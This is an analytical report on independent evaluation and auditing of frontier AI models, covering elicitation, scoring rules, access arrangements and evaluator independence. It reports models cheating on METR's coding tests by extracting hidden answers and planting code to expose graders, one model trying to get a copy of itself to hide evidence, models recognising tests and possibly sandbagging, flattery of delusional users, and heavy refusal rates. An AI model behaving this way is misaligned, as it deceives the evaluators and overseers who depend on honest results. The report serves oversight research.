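Weak elicitation is the most direct cause of evaluations wrongly finding a model safe. OpenAI went unusually far to avoid it with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI says it retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, to estimate what a malicious user could achieve. Outside assessors reviewed the method, and OpenAI changed it in response to their comments. Few outsiders have the computing power or expertise to run such an experiment, so most rely on instructions and tools to elicit a model's capabilities.

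Good elicitation takes time, and evaluators rarely have much. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, five business days with Astra before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit, but ended up with four days. According to a standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Rushed evaluations mostly err by understating what a model can do, because an evaluator who runs out of time has usually not tried every way of eliciting the ability.

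Test tasks also differ from real use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans could lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very hard to ensure that results hold outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, said the problem grows as evaluators move from a model to a whole product and then to several AI systems working together, because each step adds more variables.

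Another problem is that a benchmark becomes "saturated" once the leading models get nearly everything right. It can then no longer show how far apart the models are, or how far any of them exceeds the level it was built to detect. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that Anthropic's tests of autonomous work are fully saturated and that the company now judges this ability by general impression. A developer can use an easy test to support a claim that its model is below a threshold only while the model fails the test. Once the model passes, the developer needs a harder test or some other kind of evidence.

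### One model, three measurements

The evaluator's scoring rules can determine the result even when the tasks are good. In June 2026 METR (2026) measured OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its "time horizon", a widely quoted gauge of how well models work without help. METR set the model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The 50 percent time horizon is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, and the model may take much more or less, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026).

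GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, its intermediate submissions included hidden code that would reveal the tests METR was using to grade it.

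| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50 percent time horizon | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Long tasks strongly influence the estimate, and excluding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

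None of the three rules is obviously right. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, since the model might have been able to do the work without the shortcut. Counting it as success credits the model with programming skill it didn't demonstrate, although finding a hole in a test environment is also a skill, and a worrying one. A company that published only the first figure would be following METR's normal method, and its readers would place the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February. Readers who saw only the last figure would think the model could do nearly seven weeks of human work.

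METR considered none of the figures robust, but it still concluded that the model did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This is a reasonable way to judge a model that resembles its predecessors, but it would work badly for a model that broke with the trend, which is the case thresholds are meant to catch. METR also relied for part of its evidence on the company whose model it was testing.

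The measurement was easier to interpret a few models earlier. METR estimated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range supported METR's conclusion that the model added little risk.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would. It may also deliberately do worse at a dangerous task, which evaluators call sandbagging. OpenAI lets some assessors read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers, partly because sandbagging may be visible only there.

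In 2026, evidence accumulated that models recognise when they are being tested. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about the evaluation environment and show substantial awareness of its own situation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 revised the model's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online, after Anthropic discovered that the model had reached some answers in unintended ways. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement quoted by NPR that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in settings where models believe nobody is watching.

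METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch something worse. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since those models might have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR of incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour.

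If METR is right, a good score for behaviour is hard to interpret on its own. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model achieved the best result so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, which covers thousands of simulated scenarios. That score could come from better behaviour or from a better ability to spot simulations. Anthropic has added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents, which should make the audit more realistic, but it acknowledges that the testing still has limits.

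Behavioural evidence still has some value when models can recognise tests. Mallen thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that when current models game a task, they are not pursuing a long-term goal beyond it. But METR argues that testing a model shortly before release can't establish whether it has learned to evade monitoring. To establish that, an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

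### How access changes the risk of a false all-clear

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides an evaluator's access into access to the model, information about it, and time. The taxonomy is a response to the European Union's code of practice for large models, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The paper combines the three dimensions into three access levels, each including everything in the one before.

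| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Put questions to it, including versions without safety training, and read its reasoning | Retrain it on the evaluator's own data; see how probable it considers each output | Inspect and alter its internal workings |
| Information | Outline of training topics; the product's standing instructions; details of safeguards | Settings used in the product; detailed description of the developer's own tests | Full internal test reports; detailed breakdown of training data |
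| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |
| Suited to | Minor updates and low-risk models | Large jumps in ability | Step changes in ability, or releases that depend on the result |

Deeper access to a model makes rare dangerous answers easier to detect. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 200 attempts. An evaluator who can only ask questions has a 78 percent chance of seeing no dangerous answer in 50 attempts. An evaluator who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to its outputs can estimate the risk with far fewer attempts. Retraining can bring out abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal, and access to the internal workings may show that a model is performing below its ability. Charnock and colleagues found no case in which an outside evaluator had tried using access to the internal workings of a model whose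 weights were not public.

Information about a model helps evaluators decide what to test and how to interpret the results. If they know the training data included material on a dangerous subject, they can design tests for it. If they have the product's standing instructions, they can tell whether a model failed to answer because it didn't know or because the developer had told it not to. The developer's internal results can reveal a poor method or a finding that contradicts the published one.

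More time allows evaluators to build new tests and repeat those that went wrong. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only the obvious problems. Having plenty of time, information or access to the model can't fully make up for a lack of the others. Some hidden behaviours are very hard to find by asking the model questions, even for someone who knows exactly what went into the training data. An evaluator with four days can't make much use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

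Giving evaluators access creates risks and extra work for the developer. An evaluator could leak trade secrets or a way around the safeguards, and staff have to supervise the work. A model may also change so much in 20 business days that the evaluators test a different version from the one released. Charnock and colleagues believe that secure connections and on-site work can control most of the security risk, and that Level 2 is already feasible. In practice, evaluators have had much less time. Outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, and SecureBio had four days with Astra, a fifth of the minimum for Level 1, even though OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity.

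### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Rival developers have expertise that many outside evaluators lack. In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and published the results on the same day in August. Both companies relaxed some of the filters around their models so that the tests could run.

*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. A version of Claude played the user in long simulated conversations, and another Claude model scored the results, usually without being told which model it was scoring. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 matched or outperformed Anthropic's best public models on most of the tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with clearly harmful requests more readily than the researchers expected. Some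 of the models gave detailed advice on attacking sporting events or dams, often after a simple direct request. All the models sometimes flattered users, and some came to encourage users who appeared to be delusional.

OpenAI (2025) found that Claude models obeyed a developer's instructions well when a user tried to override them, but resisted some other attacks less well than o3 and o4-mini did. On questions designed to provoke false statements, Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time. Declining avoided many errors but made the models less useful, and when they did answer, they were still often wrong.

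Neither company claimed that the results allowed an exact comparison, and the reasons apply to evaluation in general. In one test, OpenAI reused attacks that people had developed against its own models, which favoured Claude because nobody had looked for Claude's particular weaknesses. In another, Claude looked worse than o3 until OpenAI corrected for mistakes by the automatic grader. Anthropic couldn't use tests that required access to the models' private reasoning. Its scores also depended so heavily on a fairly arbitrary set of 250 starting prompts that Bowman and colleagues call the absolute values meaningless.

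The exercise was still worth doing because it tested each company's models in scenarios that their developer had not devised. But the models were already on the market, so no release depended on the outcome. OpenAI also reported that it was already working on most of the problems Anthropic found.

### The verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

Developers sometimes reach yes-or-no judgements from mixed evidence, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. Anthropic concluded that the model had reached CB-1, the lower of its two weapons thresholds, but not CB-2, the higher one, which covers help with novel weapons.

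Anthropic reached the second conclusion largely by comparison, and no single score decided it. Across all the tests, Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, released three weeks earlier. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 had already placed that model below CB-2, with some uncertainty, because of weaknesses that Anthropic considered disqualifying. Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of these weaknesses, and Anthropic judged that they limited its ability to replace scarce human experts.

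Comparing a model with an earlier one is sensible when the two are similar, but any uncertainty about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Small differences between successive models could also add up until one crosses the threshold unnoticed, unless someone regularly compares the latest model with the threshold itself. Anthropic's attention to specific weaknesses guards against this to some extent, because the disappearance of a weakness is a clear reason to reassess the model.

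The weaknesses Anthropic cited for Claude Opus 5 in July included needless checking of its own work and a tendency to overcomplicate tasks. Mowshowitz objects that the model should be judged by what a skilled user could get out of it, and a skilled user might correct both habits with better instructions. If so, Anthropic mistook a limit of its elicitation for a limit of the model. The objection is plausible, but settling it would take an experiment in which experts try to coach the model out of these habits.

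Anthropic had also changed the wording of the CB-2 threshold in May. Under the old wording, a model could reach the threshold by giving significant help to people trying to develop novel weapons. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, argues that the new version is strictly harder to reach, since a model could help such people a great deal without replacing a leading specialist. The same test results might have supported a different verdict under the old wording.

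Anthropic did not rely on the verdict alone, and released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, its most capable models for general use. If these safeguards work, they make a mistaken verdict less dangerous. To check the verdict itself, an outsider would need to see the sessions in which the weaknesses appeared and have enough time with the model to try to overcome those weaknesses.

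## Who the outside evaluators are, what they may see and what they may publish

Outsiders who want to check a verdict like the one on Opus 5.5 depend on the developer for nearly everything they need, including the model, the records and the staff who ran the tests. The developer therefore decides who gets access and on what terms.

Most of the organisations that have gained access are small and specialised, like SecureBio. METR measures what models can do and studies whether companies can control them. Apollo Research looks for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions, and Goodfire builds tools for studying how models work internally. OpenAI uses outside evaluators to run their own tests of dangerous capabilities, to review its methods, and to try out models on real tasks in their field of expertise.

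An evaluator's independence depends on who chooses it, who pays it, what it may see and who controls what it publishes. It can be independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, a nonprofit that takes no money from a developer learns little if the developer shows it only the finished product, and an evaluator with full access may be unable to disclose what it finds.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

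The best test of how auditors' honesty depends on who chooses and pays them comes from Gujarat, a heavily industrial state in western India. After a 1996 court order, the more polluting factories there had to have a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state's pollution regulator.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to change these rules for two years at 233 randomly chosen factories out of 473. The researchers assigned auditors to these factories at random, instead of letting the factories choose, and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers then repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements (a "back-check"). In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

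Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59 percent. The new rules made auditors 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters accounted for most of the fall. Auditors who worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the false reporting was due mainly to the old rules rather than to the auditors themselves.

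The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without back-checks, or how much a central pool would have achieved without either. The regulator could also shut a factory down, which gave the factories a reason to care about an honest report.

A larger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that smoke contains a definite amount of dust, which a second engineer can measure, while the result of an AI evaluation can depend on how it is scored. METR got three very different time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same data by changing one scoring rule. A second team could catch invented results by repeating a benchmark on the same version of a model. A second team would be much less useful for checking a judgement that a company's argument about risk is sound, because two honest evaluators might disagree. Still, the experiment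 is a warning about auditors whom the audited company can replace. The Gujarat auditors were also supposed to be independent third parties, and most of the violations never reached the regulator.

### Who could pay

METR is funded by donations and, according to METR's *Featured Research*, accepts no compensation for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access to models and free tokens, the units of text that developers normally charge customers for. Refusing payment removes the most obvious reason to please a developer, but a developer can still stop giving METR access, without which it can do little to evaluate frontier models.

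Some organisations have rules against financial ties. Anthropic wants its outside evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the company and receiving no funding from it, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. Apollo Research commits in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* to keeping anyone with a financial interest in a company off the evaluation of that company. Other ties are harder to write a rule for. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, now one of its assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal speaks well of Goodfire, but it may still have a conflict of interest when assessing a client that might make another offer.

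*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) offers the fullest set of proposals. It proposes that auditors disclose their financial relationships, and that people observe a waiting period before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction. It also proposes standard contract terms to make it harder for developers to shop around for a lenient auditor, and calls for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit.

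The proposed model for supervising the auditors is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The board inspects the firms that audit listed companies, and fees charged to those companies fund most of its work. But listed companies still choose and pay their own auditors. An AI version would have checks similar to the back-checks in Gujarat, but not the random assignment of auditors or the central payment.

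A central pool for AI would be affordable. As a hypothetical example, a 0.1 percent levy on developers' combined sales of $100 billion would raise $100 million a year. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, which was an exceptional sum for an evaluator. If developers ran the pool, however, the original problem would return. A government could run it instead, but officials could then favour or punish companies through the choice of evaluator, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from political as well as commercial influence.

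Random assignment would be harder to copy than the pool. Gujarat had many auditors who could all measure smoke, whereas only a few organisations can judge a frontier developer, and they specialise in different things. SecureBio, for example, would be the wrong organisation to examine a training run for signs of deception. A lottery among the two or three organisations qualified for each job is possible, but the winner might have to spend weeks learning how the developer works before finding anything.

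Donations avoid these problems, but donors can lose interest, and their opinions about AI may influence what evaluators study. Insurers could pay for audits to price their policies, and Brundage and colleagues hope that clearer rules on insurance will raise demand. But an insurer has little reason to study a catastrophe too large for any policy to cover. A mixture of funders seems the most promising, because an evaluator could keep working if it lost one. Many of the paper's contributors work at organisations that would do the auditing, or at an insurer of AI companies, and would benefit from a larger market, though the tighter rules they propose would also apply to their own field.

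### How sure an audit can make anyone

Brundage and colleagues also propose a scale of four "AI Assurance Levels", which grade an audit by how much confidence its conclusions deserve.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mostly assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The peak of current practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
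| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and assess risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out deception by the company that would materially affect the findings | Not yet feasible |

The levels differ mainly in what a dishonest company could get away with. Suppose a developer claims that it records everything its AI agents do on its internal network. An auditor who relies on the company might read a sample of records that the company chose. With wider access, the auditor could choose the sample and ask engineers whether any agents run outside the recording system. To rule out deception, the auditor would have to establish that no unrecorded agents exist, which nobody currently knows how to do for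 a company with vast data centres.

These levels cover more than Charnock and colleagues' access levels, which concern tests of a single model. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to also examine a company's security, decision-making and internal use of models, since a company can be dangerous even if every model it releases passes its tests. They also want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse when those conditions change.

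Nobody has officially graded the agreements of autumn 2026. METR's work inside Anthropic has several features of AAL-2, since METR can look across the company and doesn't have to take Anthropic's statements on trust. OpenAI's assessors see a good deal of non-public material, but on narrow questions, so most of their work looks closer to AAL-1.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic announced its terms for METR's access on 15 October. CNA reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. They may not see customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on the same risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*.

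The exclusion of architecture could become important because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning appears as readable text, which evaluators rely on to detect deception. A person familiar with earlier negotiations told Reuters (carried by CNA) that evaluators and developers often clash because valuable trade secrets can also be evidence about risk.

METR may publish its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require redactions in narrowly defined categories. METR can publicly disagree with a redaction, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. This warns readers when something important is missing.

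METR is the only evaluator in the top tier of a three-tier system. Evaluators in the middle tier get less access but have similar publication rights. Those in the bottom tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio started in the bottom tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic could in principle block publication of an unfavourable review, but it had let SecureBio publish a pilot review of the previous report and said it would consider giving SecureBio wider rights. Anthropic was also working on a partnership with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and talking to Hugging Face.

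Days before the announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, though one source said Anthropic had recently become more open. The day before the announcement, METR published a proposal asking developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic's terms satisfy much of this proposal.

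Anthropic compared the arrangement to banking, where supervisors station examiners permanently inside the largest banks. The comparison fits the daily work, but bank examiners represent an authority that can order a bank to change, and banks can't choose that authority as Anthropic chose METR. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could reduce the company's influence over the arrangement by using its power to demand outside reviews of risk reports. The trust had not used that power when Mowshowitz examined the August report in *Anthropic Risk Report*, and he urged it to do so next time.

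### OpenAI's four assessors

In July and August, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research each send one researcher to test its internal monitoring for three weeks. The two researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff, but OpenAI had them escorted on site and supplied devices that could not leave the premises, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They found weaknesses that OpenAI said it had fixed, but the researchers had not verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently reveal the fact that it had done so.

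On 16 November, two months after Altman's pledge of employee-like access, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a research lab that studies how to test AI systems. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. OpenAI promised the assessors source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, "based on what each evaluation needs". That condition makes their access very different from an employee's, because an employee can look into something before knowing whether it will be needed.

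| Evaluator and host | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and practices across the company | Similar to Anthropic's risk assessors, with three exclusions | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Agreed models, data and periods; staff whom OpenAI approves | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, though not because a finding is unfavourable |
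| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a monitoring test under discussion | Saved versions of the model, records of its behaviour and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Gaps in OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | OpenAI redacts confidential information first |
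| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings |

Apollo's agreement is the most detailed. Six of its researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months and can suggest employees to talk to. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it would be technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to its intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because it could make the company look bad.

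Under a special rule, Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week in the spring, for instance, Apollo might establish this from the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also lets the company delay or suppress true statements about events that left no written trace. The right to report a refusal is an improvement on the summer pilot.

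METR's role at OpenAI is narrower than METR had proposed. METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only for one run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries things and earns rewards. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI acknowledged the difference in a footnote to its announcement. Mother Jones is critical of the whole programme, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright.

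Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, argued that this is not what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, she says that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She says conversations with employees help evaluators find their blind spots. If an employee OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo's team, the team must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

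OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it has a process for confirming what they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, chosen because they matter most for assessing key safety claims.

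The reply is a reasonable defence of a pilot, but it doesn't excuse falling short of the pledge. Anyone can compare an assessor's access with an employee's without an industry standard, and Anthropic had offered access much closer to an employee's a month earlier. Mowshowitz still thinks people should welcome the agreements, which seems right. OpenAI let credible critics examine unreleased models when no law required it to, though it kept more control over the investigation than its chief executive had suggested it would.

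### What reviewers have published

METR's reviews of Anthropic offer the best evidence so far of whether an evaluator will criticise the company that invited it. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of the section of Anthropic's February risk report on the danger that models might automate AI research with catastrophic results. METR found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion, though the conclusion might still have been correct.

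According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic gave METR a draft of its own internal review and answered more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions. This mattered because the section relied substantially on such evidence, including Anthropic's internal tests of research ability and its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR published its original review together with an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make, so readers could see what METR had thought before Anthropic responded.

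Anthropic kept inviting METR after a critical review, so criticism evidently doesn't always end an evaluator's access. But METR criticized an argument in a report, and its criticism did not stop a product release. Nobody yet knows how a developer would treat an evaluator whose findings stopped a release.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published later the same month, covered four companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' chain of thought and examine non-public evidence about how the companies controlled their AI agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and then a public one. According to METR, the companies could approve which non-public evidence it disclosed but had no editorial control. METR considers its access more direct and its editorial independence greater than in earlier evaluations. It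 tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

A joint report spreads any embarrassment across the four companies, whereas a developer reviewed alone may look worse than rivals that reveal nothing. A company's absence from a second round would also be more noticeable. But any company can still leave, and METR depended on each of them for permission to use its evidence.

In October and November METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August risk report, one on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and one on automated research. For the second, it read both the public version and a private one, which allowed a comparison that no one without access to the unpublished material could have made. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration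 that was occurring".

METR published a separate and much longer investigation of the same subject on 5 November. From mid-August to late October, it had studied internal data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 key staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, though this estimate was very uncertain.

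Using Anthropic's own index of benchmark results, METR found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with an earlier model. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. These figures matter because Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the pace of progress. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

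The public could see only part of the evidence for these findings. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The project agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information. METR could describe its access in general terms, say that Anthropic had made redactions, and indicate whether a finding depended on redacted material. METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

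Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. But he wrote that an exact account of what was driving the acceleration would be commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. He also said that METR's project is separate from the embedded evaluators and began well before they arrived.

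The argument about helping others go faster is a good one, but outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material it covers. A trick for training models more cheaply is both a trade secret and a possible hazard, so Anthropic would have wanted to remove it for either reason. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to boards, and in some cases to regulators, and a redacted one to the public. Mowshowitz, who accepts the redactions as a condition of having the report at all, proposes that Congress demand the complete text. Either proposal would let someone other than Anthropic and METR judge whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions.

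### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators inside a company learn a lot from employees, who may hesitate to talk if they think they could lose their jobs for it. In early October 2026, it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face incident.

Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or when. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.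 He took this as a hint that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that the three wrote to OpenAI's safety bodies that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak freely. They also urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators.

OpenAI gave a different account in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It said a thorough investigation had found clear violations of its policies on sensitive information, and a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers' letter described. It said the decisions to fire the researchers "were not about raising safety concerns or speaking out", and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It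 also said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors, and it signed four the following month.

The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI did not specify the breach, which is common in employment disputes, so the researchers can't rebut the accusation publicly. The researchers can't prove what motivated the company. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, found that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, and that people at OpenAI had not commented.

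The dismissals can discourage employees from talking to evaluators even if OpenAI was justified. An engineer who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding the same mistake, so the safest course is to tell evaluators as little as possible. Written rules on what staff may share would help more than general assurances. Anthropic's encouragement to treat METR's team as colleagues is a step in that direction. OpenAI's list of approved contacts is more restrictive, but it is also a step, since someone on the list at least knows that OpenAI has authorised the conversation.

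### Few evaluators for a growing job

Very few people carry out the evaluations under the 2026 agreements. Six METR employees cover the risks, incidents and practices of Anthropic, which has thousands of staff, and METR must also assess OpenAI's largest training run. When METR and a partner organisation looked into the Hugging Face incident, three investigators had six days on site in total. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

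METR raised enough in 2026 that money is no longer its most obvious limit. It needs people who understand frontier models well enough to argue with the developers who built them, and those developers want to hire the same people. Brundage and colleagues worry about whether evaluators can grow quickly without lowering their standards. They propose accrediting auditors by speciality and letting several small organisations combine for one audit, so that no single one has to master biology, security and corporate governance. They also want legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established practice.

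Evaluators also have to keep secrets, which is hard for a small organisation. AI companies worry that an evaluator's staff could take proprietary information to a rival, and METR now works inside two companies that compete directly. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models and later probed its systems, although it believed they had obtained no sensitive information. A serious leak could give every developer a reason to restrict access at the same time. Because METR does so much of the two companies' outside evaluation, a mistake in its methods could go uncorrected at both.

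## What developers publish and how complete it is

Few people will see the internal records that METR and SecureBio have seen. Customers, journalists, academics and most legislators have to judge a developer by the documents it publishes, which vary widely in what they claim and how much of it a reader can check.

### System cards, risk reports, safety cases and incident reports

A system card usually appears on the day a model goes on sale. The developer uses it to state which capability thresholds the model has reached and to argue that the safeguards are adequate for release. The evidence is mostly test results, and there can be a lot of it. Anthropic used more than 200 pages for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. An outsider with an account can rerun the public benchmarks and try to get around the product's filters, but needs the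 developer to grant access to repeat a test that used private questions or a version of the model without safety training.

Developers also revise system cards after publication. Some revisions are trivial, such as Anthropic lowering a BrowseComp score for Claude Opus 4.6 from 83.97 to 83.73 percent. More importantly, six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests and wrote that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings. Customers who read the card before this revision saw a less cautious description of the same evidence.

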